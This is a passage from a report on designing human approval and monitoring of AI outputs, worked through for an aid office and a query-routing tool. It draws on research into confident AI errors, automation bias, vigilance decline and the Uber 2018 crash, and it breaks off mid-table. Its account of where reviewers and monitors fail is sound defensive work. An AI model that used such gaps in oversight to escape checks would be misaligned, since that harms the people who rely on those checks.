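The office can use both kinds of review. Suppose an error in a certain kind of message costs $300, which is below the break-even of $404. Suppose the tool can flag 100 of every 1,000 messages as doubtful, and that 11% of the flagged messages are wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 2%, but the break-even is now about $73 for flagged messages and $807 for the rest. At $300 per error, the office should require approval for the flagged messages and monitor the rest.

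| Arrangement, per 1,000 messages | Harm | Review and delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every message | $2,400 | $5,000 | $7,400 |
| Monitor every message | $5,820 | $400 | $6,220 |
| Approve flagged messages, monitor the rest | $3,939 | $860 | $4,799 |

These figures exclude spoiled messages. The mixed arrangement costs the least overall, but it causes more harm than requiring approval for every message, because nine of the twenty errors are in unflagged messages, and the monitor sees few of those messages.

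Each additional review brings less benefit if the office starts with the cases where review helps most. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that the best policy for a fixed number of reviews is to take the cases with the largest expected saving and stop when the next review would cost more than it saves. Its calculation includes the reviewer's misses and false alarms.

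Review isn't always most useful for the answers most likely to be wrong. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks answers by review value, which is the chance of error multiplied by how easily a reviewer could repair it and by its impact, divided by the cost of review. In a test on 720 answers, half of them wrong, there was enough capacity to review 20%. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. After repairs, however, 88% of the wrong answers remained uncorrected when ranked by risk alone, compared with 72% when ranked by review value.

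That improvement came mainly from errors that were easy to fix, such as wrong numbers. The new ranking left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because many of them were hard to fix. It also did not count the benefit of withholding a bad answer. An approver can always refuse to send a message, even without knowing what it should say, so an organisation that uses this ranking for approvals should give less weight to how easily an error can be fixed.

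For AI agents, the choice can depend on the type of action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching approval, monitoring and batch review to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable. An agent might search a case file freely but need approval to delete it. Such a rule doesn't rely on the agent to recognise its own mistakes.

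### Why confident errors slip through

Routing by confidence sends a case to a person when the AI system's confidence is low. This works for low-confidence errors, but it misses errors the system makes with high confidence, such as misreading a table the same way every time.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested three small language models on questions about company filings and ran each question eight more times. Even when all eight answers matched the original, 15–23% were wrong on the harder of the two question sets. In many of these cases, the model had found the right figures but made a mistake in the calculation. Sending the least confident 20% of answers to review, judged by signals in the models' output, caught 32–38% of all errors but only 7–25% of the confident ones. A random 20% of answers would have included about 20% of the confident errors, so the signals were at best slightly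 better than chance at catching them, and sometimes worse.

Detectors that read a model's internal activity did better, catching 26–40% of the confident errors. They require access to the model's internals, so most organisations that rent a model from a supplier could not use them. A detector trained on one set of questions also worked poorly on the other.

Larger models have the same problem. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models financial questions whose answers lay among irrelevant documents. Under the original scoring, the models stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers. A later, provisional scoring accepted more answers as correct and lowered that share to about half, which is still far too high for a confidence filter to be the only safeguard.

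Asking again in slightly different words may not expose confident errors either. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) found that these errors were not clearly more sensitive to small disturbances than confident correct answers. Letting an older model, GPT-4.1 mini, decline to answer cut its confident errors from 21.1% of questions to 2.8%, but it then answered only 42.7% of them. At that rate, an office with 1,000 messages would have to handle 573 by hand.

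A high confidence threshold can still be useful if the organisation finds it by testing. In a legal test in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), some questions had no correct option. GPT-6 Luna chose an option anyway on 60% of those questions, and its stated confidence in its wrong choices averaged 91%. Rejecting answers below 90% removed many of the mistakes, but the researchers needed questions with known answers to find that threshold. A threshold for one model may also be useless for another. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored models on how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy, and the scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367 (lower is better).

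Using a second AI model as a check has a similar weakness. In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026), people were to review the cases that the two models did not settle. But the accepted cases included 46 in which the models had wrongly reported that no match existed, and reviewing only the disagreements would have missed all of them.

The remedy is to review some of the unflagged cases too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the main US food-aid programme. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary review raised that number to 25. The aid office could likewise hold all flagged messages for approval, plus a few of the others chosen at random.

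### What a veto window adds

In the example, a veto window would let the monitor prevent all the harm from an error caught in time, instead of undoing half of it, raising u from 50% to 100%. But if the monitor still reads only one message in ten, the share of harm prevented only doubles, from 3% to 6%, and the window delays every message, including the nine in ten that the monitor doesn't read.

The window helps more if the monitor reads more messages, or if something directs the monitor to the ones that need checking. The office could hold flagged messages until a caseworker approves them and give the rest a short window, during which the caseworker looks for patterns such as the same wrong date in twenty messages. The window must be longer than the longest gap between checks and should not run out overnight, when nobody is there.

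### What the calculation leaves out

The formula uses the average harm of an error, which can be badly misleading when disasters are rare. If 99 errors in 100 cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million, the average is about $10,100, and approval is clearly worth it in the first example. But someone who estimates the average from 50 past errors has about a 60% chance of never having seen the disaster, in which case they would choose monitoring. A record with no errors is also weak evidence. Lonkar calculates that it takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand. Where a disaster is conceivable, the organisation should consider what the worst plausible error would cost, even if it has never happened.

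Errors can also be linked. The formula treats twenty wrong deadlines scattered over a year the same as twenty on one day in one village, although the second case could be worse because neighbours might be unable to help each other. Linked errors can favour monitoring, since someone watching the overall pattern may notice what an approver reading single messages does not. They also make it risky to rely on several AI models to catch each other's mistakes. Sánchez found that the six models tended to fail on the same questions. Among questions that at least one model got wrong, the share that most of the models got wrong was 47% under the original scoring and 14% under the provisional one.

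The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a wrong deadline costs the office $20 in staff time and the family $600. The office will choose monitoring if it counts only its own loss, but approval if it also counts the family's. Lijo notes that the harm from an error that gets past review often falls on someone other than the worker. The organisation should therefore estimate the harm from the point of view of the people affected, preferably after asking them. A dollar figure may still understate the harm, because losing $50 is far worse for a family with no savings than for the office.

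Some protections should apply whatever the break-even calculation shows. A legal right to a human decision applies even when a review costs more than the harm it prevents, and an organisation may not excuse discrimination by pointing to a low average error rate. Lonkar's framework similarly sets fixed limits for critical errors, which a system must meet however well it scores overall. The aid office could set such a limit for each group it serves. Its 2% error rate might consist of 1% for the 900 families who write in the main local language and 11% for the 100 who write in another, and no saving on the first group would make that fair to the second.

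## Setting up approval that catches errors

Whether approval is worthwhile depends heavily on the share of errors that reviewers catch. A written procedure doesn't show what that share is, and much of the research on people who check machines suggests that they miss many errors. An organisation that needs an approval step therefore has to design the reviewer's job so that they have a realistic chance of noticing a mistake.

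### Green's case against relying on a reviewer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for a person to oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that people can recognise and correct bad outputs. Green concludes that the vast majority of the evidence suggests they cannot.

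Automation bias leads reviewers into two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following the tool's bad advice, as when a caseworker approves a refusal although the family's papers contradict it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the tool didn't flag it, such as an absent signature. According to Green, training weakens automation bias but does not eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the machine's output.

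People also misjudge when to disagree with machines. London police officers who checked matches from live face recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from the scores that predict a defendant's behaviour before trial, frequently to detain people whom the tool recommended for release. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

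Green thinks better training can't fully solve this, because the task is badly matched to the people who do it. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, even though judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

He also objects that the reviewer's presence makes a bad tool look safe. The agency can praise the algorithm when it works and blame the reviewer when it doesn't. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had put the face recognition system's error rate at 96%.

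Green would require the institution to justify the tool before anyone uses it. An agency would have to show in writing that the use crosses no red line, that the decision suits an algorithm and that the tool is reliable. It would also need experimental evidence that people can oversee the tool, first from laypeople and then from the staff who would do the work. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, does when a department wants new surveillance technology.

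Green would base people's role on the kind of decision and the tool's reliability. If the decision follows fixed rules and the tool has proved reliable, the tool should mainly make it, with people supervising at most. If the decision calls for judgement about individual circumstances and the tool is unreliable, people should decide without it. In the remaining cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the tool only where rigorous research shows that it helps.

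None of this makes monitoring generally better than approval, since a monitor is just as prone to automation bias and usually has less time for each case. Green explicitly rejects simply removing the reviewer. For an organisation choosing between the two, his argument is mainly a reason to test approval before relying on it, and to drop a tool that would be acceptable only if reviewers caught most of its errors. A small aid organisation can't run a public consultation for every tool, but it can give ten caseworkers old cases with known answers and see which errors they catch.

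### Whether professionals do better

Much of the older evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to try hard. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers on tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on tasks from their own work, and where studies did find it in such experts, the evidence was much weaker. This is probably the best reply to Green, but more recent trials with professionals and language models are less reassuring.

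*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group whose recommendations had no planted errors. If the whole gap came from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases would have been about 23 percentage points lower.

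The physicians were free to ignore the advice, but about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

An experiment with caseworkers more closely resembles the aid office's situation. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food-aid programme. The 31 who worked alone got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers set the suggestions' accuracy at levels from 53% to 100%. With suggestions that were at least 96% accurate, caseworkers got 76% right.

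Wrong suggestions, however, cut accuracy from 38% to about 19% on the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw one. On the four easy questions among them, accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%, which means many caseworkers gave up an answer they would otherwise have known. The exact size of that drop is uncertain with so few questions. The caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04), and how often they agreed with it did not differ significantly with its quality.

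These figures understate how many errors an approver could prevent. Caseworkers who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong answer were counted as wrong, but an approver can keep a mistaken letter from the family by holding it, even without knowing the right answer.

### Which errors reviewers catch

The catch rate depends strongly on the type of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse-gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors that required them to apply a rule about which emissions count. A caseworker might similarly notice a misspelt name far more often than a misapplied eligibility rule, even though the misapplied rule costs the family money.

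Some errors can't be seen by checking one case at a time. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested 528 people who chose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one (University of Washington, 2025). When the AI favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time (*BiasLab*, 2026). An approver who looked at one of these choices would have seen a good candidate. So someone has to compare approved decisions across groups, even if approvers read each file carefully.

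### When the reviewer makes the result worse

In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers who saw nearly perfect suggestions from a chatbot got 76% of the answers right, but they would have got at least 96% right by copying it every time. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), one group of people helped by a language model was right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone.

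*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. According to MIT Sloan, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, and combinations were most promising where people outperformed the AI. AI has improved greatly since then, so people probably outperform it on fewer tasks now.

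If reviewers lower accuracy and nothing else is at stake, the organisation should let the tool decide and monitor it, where the law allows. But average accuracy on a test leaves out some of what an approver contributes, because the person and the AI usually see the same facts in an experiment. In practice, a caseworker who has met a family may know something that nobody entered into the system, and a better model would still lack that information. Green concedes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors in a risk score. They also had the reports about each family, which may be why they did better than most.

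A family is also owed an answer from someone who can explain the refusal and change it. The approver can give that answer only after understanding the case, so approval doesn't serve this purpose if the approver merely signs. Approval still prevents some harm when reviewers catch only a fifth of the errors, provided they leave correct outputs alone.

### How much the reviewer can contribute

The experiments mostly tested people who saw a finished suggestion and accepted or replaced it. Chiodo and colleagues argue that this arrangement is part of the problem. They divide human involvement into three classes, from trivial monitoring, through endpoint action, to involved interaction, in which the machine consults the person several times along the way.

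The risks of human review depend on the reviewer's role. A reviewer who can only accept or stop is especially prone to automation bias and fatigue, or may lack the courage to stop the process. When the reviewer makes a single decision at the end, the outcome depends on whether the screen gives them what they need at that moment. When the system asks the reviewer many questions, roles can become unclear, small biases can accumulate, and frequent clicking can be mistaken for real influence.

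Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five categories. The examples in the table apply them to the aid office.

| Where the failure lies | Example in the aid office |
|---|---|
| The machine | The tool misreads a date of birth and treats a pensioner as able to work |
| The process | The case reaches the caseworker five minutes before the payment deadline |
| The interface | The screen shows a score but not the family's documents |
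| The person | A tired caseworker trusts a tool that has been right all week |
| Outside pressure | A donor insists that the office settle every claim within a day |

Only one row of the table concerns the caseworker's attention, so an office that responds to every missed error with more training won't fix most of the causes.

They recommend back-and-forth interaction where possible. For the aid office, the tool could ask whether a cousin's income counts towards the household before calculating anything, then ask whether the family's rent has changed. Each question shows the caseworker something about what the tool is doing, so the caseworker can correct a wrong assumption before it becomes hidden in a score. The tool could instead list a result for every combination of answers at the end, but twenty yes-or-no questions would produce more than a million results.

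But responsibility becomes harder to trace. If a caseworker approves one finished letter, it is clear who approved it but not how the tool reached its result. Having the caseworker answer twelve questions makes the steps easier to follow, but even a complete record may not show which answer led to a wrong refusal. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility unavoidable. The office could reduce it by rerunning the case with one answer changed, although a language model may give different results even when nothing has changed.

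Their argument is almost entirely theoretical, and they did not test whether reviewers who answer more questions catch more errors. It seems sensible to ask the caseworker for input on the two or three facts that most often decide a case and to keep one named person responsible for the final answer.

### Choosing the reviewers

An office should pick reviewers who could have made the decision without the tool. People most often miss the errors that they can spot only if they know the rules. Inexperienced staff gain from AI but may also be more likely to accept its mistakes, as the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* notes about resident doctors and non-specialists. Long service doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since years of experience were only weakly associated with it in the SNAP experiment.

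Reviewers' attitudes towards AI may matter more. Beck and colleagues found that the workers checking emissions figures were more accurate if they were sceptical of AI, because they missed fewer errors. They also rejected more correct figures. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) likewise found that trust in a chatbot lowered people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, while digital literacy helped.

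Hiring only sceptics would be a mistake, because they lose their advantage when the tool is usually right and they can't tell when it's wrong. The caseworkers in Los Angeles who thought most highly of the chatbot scored better, because even a mediocre chatbot answered about as accurately as they did. A trial on old cases is a better way to choose reviewers than a questionnaire about attitudes, because the office can count the errors each person catches and the correct outputs each person spoils.

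### What reviewers see first

A reviewer should see the evidence before the tool's answer. If the screen opens on "Not eligible" in red, the caseworker reads the family's papers looking for reasons to agree. The screen should show the papers first, then the rule that applies, and then the tool's answer, with a link from each claim to the passage that supports it.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a claimant has met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give when the other side does not respond. The assistant cited the passages behind its findings. Reviewers who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. In one group of serious errors, they correctly rejected 33 percentage points more often.

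An explanation without evidence is less useful and can do harm. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance in some studies, but reduced it when checking the output was easy compared with solving the task alone. A caseworker can check a quotation from a payslip in seconds, but a fluent paragraph on why the household "appears financially stable" gives them nothing to check and may still persuade them.

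It also helps to show reviewers the case for more than one answer. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested "Evaluative AI", which usually means presenting evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. Participants had to choose the legal provision that a piece of online content violated. When the AI was wrong, people with this support chose correctly 28 percentage points more often than people with conventional explanations. In an exploratory analysis, *Confirmation bias* similarly found that people were more accurate on questions the model got wrong if they had seen its arguments for both answers. For a doubtful claim, the aid office could display the best reason to pay and the best reason to refuse side by side.

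Warnings on individual cases can direct reviewers' attention to the ones that need it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which cue helped. A green light could do harm when all the models make the same mistake, so reviewers should always read the file, even when the light is green.

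### The reviewer's own judgement before the machine's

One of the better-supported remedies is to hide the tool's answer until the reviewer has recorded a preliminary one. Both Green and *Trusting the Tool* report that this reduces over-reliance or improves decisions. A reviewer who has already written "eligible" has to notice the disagreement when the tool's refusal appears.

The caseworker could read the papers and choose "pay", "refuse" or "unsure" before opening the draft, without making a complete assessment. If the draft matches that choice, the caseworker checks the amount and the wording. If they differ, the caseworker goes back to the evidence or passes the case to a colleague who has seen neither answer.

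A stronger version has the AI check the human's decision, rather than the reverse. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* describes a system in which a caseworker decides on eligibility and the benefit amount. A language model then compares that decision with the case file and the state's written instructions, and flags possible errors for staff to review before payment. The model can't influence the caseworker's original decision because it runs afterward. But staff may still fail to act on a correct flag, and caseworkers may grow careless if they expect the model to catch their mistakes. The study simulated the flags, so it does not show how people would respond to them.

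Deciding first takes time, and the reversed order doesn't reduce the original work. An office that lacks the staff time to use either method on every case could use them for refusals of aid and a random share of the rest. Reviewers should not know in advance which cases will be selected.

### Time per case

AI drafts often save less time than managers expect. They saved clinicians about 20 seconds, or 7%, on each message to a patient, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, which warns that reviewing the drafts may offset the gain. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health workers in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. The system had also drafted replies to messages that nobody went on to answer, which gave staff more to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes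 Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) adds that mistakes in the drafts can take up doctors' time. In the SNAP experiment, caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without.

An organisation should therefore measure how long a proper review takes. It can time several competent people as they check real cases, including some with errors, with no queue waiting. If a review at the aid office takes six minutes and the tool produces 1,200 cases a day, reviewing them all takes 120 hours of work a day.

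Suppose the office has five reviewers, each with six hours a day for reviewing after breaks, meetings and other work. Together they have 30 hours, or 90 seconds per case. The procedure still requires a caseworker to approve every decision, but each caseworker has 240 cases and only a quarter of the time needed to review them.

If the five insist on spending six minutes on each case, they finish 300 and leave 900 for the next day. After a five-day week, 4,500 families are waiting, and clearing that backlog would take another 15 working days even if no new cases arrived. A careful team will therefore appear to be failing and will find it hard to resist pressure to speed up.

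The table shows what several arrangements would require.

| Arrangement | Review hours a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Six minutes for each of 1,200 cases | 120 | 20 |
| The same, plus two minutes for a preliminary judgement | 160 | 27 |
| The same as the first row, plus 15 minutes for each of 60 rejected outputs | 135 | 23 |
| Four and a half minutes per case, if linked evidence saves a quarter of the time | 90 | 15 |
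| Six minutes for each of 300 held cases, with monitoring for the rest | 30 | 5 |

The office needs 20 people at their desks, so if each employee is absent one working day in six, it needs to employ 24. It also needs some spare capacity, because a team that is fully occupied on an average day will fall behind on a busy one.

With only five reviewers, the office should choose the option in the last row, provided that no law or serious risk requires approval for the other 900 cases. It should pick the 300 cases for approval by how much harm an error could do, starting with refusals and reduced payments. If all 1,200 need approval, the office has to find the staff, accept fewer cases or stop using the tool. Shortening the reviews to fit the budget would keep the cost and delay of approval but provide little of the protection.

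The daily total also doesn't show how much time each case needs. A simple renewal may take two minutes and a disputed separation twenty, so a fixed time limit per case would be wrong for both. It is better to cap the number of cases per shift and let reviewers divide the time themselves. More time alone doesn't guarantee better review. Beck and colleagues found that people who spent longer tended to catch more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

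### Power to reject an output

Rejecting an output has to stop it from taking effect, and the reviewer needs options besides approving and rejecting. A caseworker should be able to approve the draft, change it, ask the family for a missing document, or pass the case to someone with more knowledge. If the only choices are to approve a doubtful refusal or send the family back to the start of the queue, many caseworkers will approve the refusal.

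Reviewers need more than formal authority to catch errors. The American judges had full power to depart from the risk scores and often used it to make outcomes harsher. The aid office could let a single caseworker turn a refusal into a payment, but require a second opinion before anyone turns a payment into a refusal. Mistaken overrides would then mostly cost the office money and would seldom leave a family without food. This suggestion is based on the likely harm and suits decisions where one outcome is clearly worse for the person concerned.

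### Recorded reasons

A record of reasons lets the office learn from disagreements and answer a family that appeals. But the extra work may discourage people from disagreeing. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues required half of the workers to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall.

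That trade may suit an archive where both mistakes matter equally, but it is a bad one if a family loses its aid because of a missed error, while a needless rejection takes only a few minutes to resolve. Green notes that some agencies require written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. Under such a rule, overriding the machine takes much more work than the single click needed to agree with it.

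The office can reduce the imbalance by asking reviewers to name, in one line, the fact or document that decided each approval or rejection. "Payslip of 3 May shows reduced hours" takes a few seconds to write and is hard to produce without opening the file. A colleague can add detail later for rejected outputs.

### No penalty for overriding

Workload targets can penalize reviewers for disagreeing with the AI system, even if no manager intends it. In the office with 90-second reviews, a caseworker who spends 15 extra minutes on a rejected output loses the time for ten other cases. If the office ranks staff by cases closed, its most careful reviewer may come last. The staffing plan should therefore include time for rejections, as in the third row of the table, and that time should not count against anyone's individual target.

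Bonuses are unlikely to solve the problem. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus for accuracy, and it made no meaningful difference, though it was only £0.75 and went only to the top tenth. A quota for overrides would be worse, because reviewers would have to find fault with correct outputs to meet it. As Green argues, an organisation that expects to override a tool frequently should improve it or stop using it.

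Blame can have the same effect as a target. A caseworker who follows the tool into a mistake can say that anyone would have done the same, but one who wrongly overrides it can't use that excuse. Managers should judge both mistakes by what the caseworker could have known at the time.

They should also look beyond the caseworker. After the fatal Uber crash in 2018, criminal and civil liability fell on the employee behind the wheel, although the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and the company had a poor safety culture. Chiodo and colleagues warn against using the human as a scapegoat. In the aid office, the caseworker's name is on the approval, but a manager chose the tool, set the caseload and decided what the screen would show. The office should record those decisions, and who made them, alongside the approvals.

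## Setting up monitoring that can stop harm in time

Under monitoring, outputs take effect whether or not anyone has checked them. The person monitoring therefore has to notice an error, understand it and act while they can still prevent harm, usually when almost everything else is going well.

### Five things a monitor needs

Suppose the staff of a large aid organisation send 10,000 internal queries a day about pay, leave, fuel receipts and broken laptops. An AI tool reads each query and sends it to a team. Sending a query to the wrong team usually delays the answer by a few hours, and reading every query first would defeat the purpose of the tool, so monitoring is reasonable. But a supervisor told only to "keep an eye on the routing" can't do much. The supervisor needs a signal that shows the error, a threshold at which the signal becomes an alarm, time to understand the alarm, authority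 to stop the tool and a way to undo what it did.

The tool's own log is a poor way to detect misrouted queries, because an entry that reads "sent to IT" looks the same whether or not IT was the right team. A query sent back by IT is a better signal, but that happens only after somebody there has opened it. A simple word check could give an earlier signal by flagging a query about payslips on its way to IT. Other errors are visible only in totals. If finance normally has 900 queries by noon and today has 200, something has probably gone wrong.

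Monitoring needs two thresholds, one for single queries and one for patterns, such as teams returning more than 3% of an hour's queries. The organisation can test both on a few weeks of old records to see how often each alarm would have gone off on an ordinary day.

The time available to correct a mistake depends on the query. If teams promise an answer by the end of the next working day, a monitor who learns of a mistake after two hours has plenty of time. A pay query on the morning of the payroll deadline may leave less than an hour, so its alarm should go to the top of the list. The monitor should also see the query, the tool's choice and the reason for the alarm on one screen, because searching three systems leaves less time to correct the mistake.

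The monitor must be able to move one query, stop the routing to one team or switch off the whole tool without first asking a manager. As with an approver's overrides, a mistaken stop shouldn't get anyone into trouble. Even a confident monitor will hesitate to switch off the tool if that leaves thousands of people without an answer, so managers also need to arrange somewhere for the queries to go, such as a shared inbox with staff who can sort them by hand.

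To undo an error, the monitor needs a list of everything the tool has sent since it last worked properly, and a way to move those queries to the right team without losing their place in the queue. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as sending a harassment complaint to the person it accuses or revealing a medical detail to colleagues. Staff should be able to send such messages to a separate address that the tool never handles.

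### Why watching is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) observed that engineers automated factories and power plants to replace operators they considered unreliable, yet asked the same operators to watch for failures and take over in the most difficult moments.

She drew on earlier studies to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor for problems, but it's then unclear who will notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

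Taking over is also harder than it looks. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, whereas a monitor who responds to an alarm starts without that knowledge. Skills also fade without practice. A supervisor who sorted queries by hand for ten years will recognise a strange one, but a successor who has only watched the tool may not. Bainbridge suggested letting operators do the work by hand for a short period in each shift. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

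Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If the routing tool resent every query that came back, staff would still get their answers and the totals would look normal, even as the tool's first choice was wrong more and more often. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". For the routing tool, this means counting the returned queries and showing the count to the monitor.

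Bainbridge, like Green, saw a problem with asking people to check a system that decides better than they do. She concluded that a monitor can't check such decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. This hardly matters for routing, because the receiving team knows whether a query belongs to it.

Later research supports her on attention. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of experiments in which people watched for rare events, such as a brief pause in the movement of a clock hand. In one of three early experiments, people detected about 85% of the events at first and 75% later. In the other two, detection fell from around 70% to just over 50% within two hours.

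The first of these researchers, Norman Mackworth, found that urging people to be more attentive made no difference. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or eliminated the decline. In a 1958 experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also helped a great deal. Weekly reminders to stay alert probably won't help monitors, so organisations should rotate them between tasks and tell them which errors they missed.

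Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may get worse at telling errors from normal events, become more reluctant to report errors, or stop paying attention for short periods. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate together. The cause matters because breaks help little if the monitor saw the error but didn't think it worth reporting. Until researchers settle the question, it seems sensible to give monitors breaks and make doubts easy to report.

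These experiments used dull, artificial tasks, and Klein and Feltmate advise caution in applying the results to real work. Queries from colleagues are more interesting than a clock hand, and the monitor can reread them. The organisation should therefore treat half an hour as a starting point for planning shifts, and adjust it after collecting its own results.

### The driver of the Uber test car

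The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the 2018 Uber crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows what happens when a company relies on a human monitor without supporting her. The car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes when it crashed, but the operator's attention had already lapsed. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

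Investigators called this a typical effect of automation complacency, which means paying too little attention to a system because it rarely fails. Operators become more likely to miss a failure as a system becomes more reliable. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

Monitoring could still have prevented the death. When the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was where an attentive driver would normally look. Braking as hard as possible within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

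But the NTSB also criticised several of the company's decisions, each of which had left more of the work to her:

- Uber's software recognised 1.2 seconds before the impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take over. After that second, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the software was not designed to brake hard merely to soften one.
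- Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, because their radar might have interfered with its equipment.
- About five months earlier, it had removed the second person from its test cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and also enter notes on a tablet.
- A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, which could have revealed the phone.

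In effect, Uber dealt with its software's false alarms by leaving real emergencies to a person who had a second to react. Bainbridge had already rejected this arrangement, writing that when a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the system.

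Uber later put a second operator back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and gradually removed the one-second delay. A new camera system alerts operators who look away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Most of these protections had been available before the crash. The Volvo came with emergency braking, Uber had previously used a second operator, and the old camera was already recording.

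### What an alarm does to the monitor's day

An alarm spares the monitor from constantly watching a screen, but checking false alarms can become too much work. Suppose the routing tool sends 0.5% of its 10,000 daily queries to the wrong team, which makes 50 errors a day. An alarm that flags 80% of the errors catches 40 and misses ten. If it also flags 2% of the 9,950 correct choices, the monitor gets 199 false alarms a day along with the 40 true ones, because the tool makes far more correct choices than errors.

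The monitor would receive 239 alarms, or one every two minutes over an eight-hour day. Five in six are false, so a monitor who closed every alarm unread would usually be right. If a proper check takes three minutes, all 239 would take almost 12 hours. A monitor with six hours for the task can spend 90 seconds on each alarm, or check half of them properly and ignore the rest.

The table compares this alarm with two other settings, and with the same alarm after the tool has improved. All the figures are illustrative.

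| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Errors with no alarm | Share of alarms that are true | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
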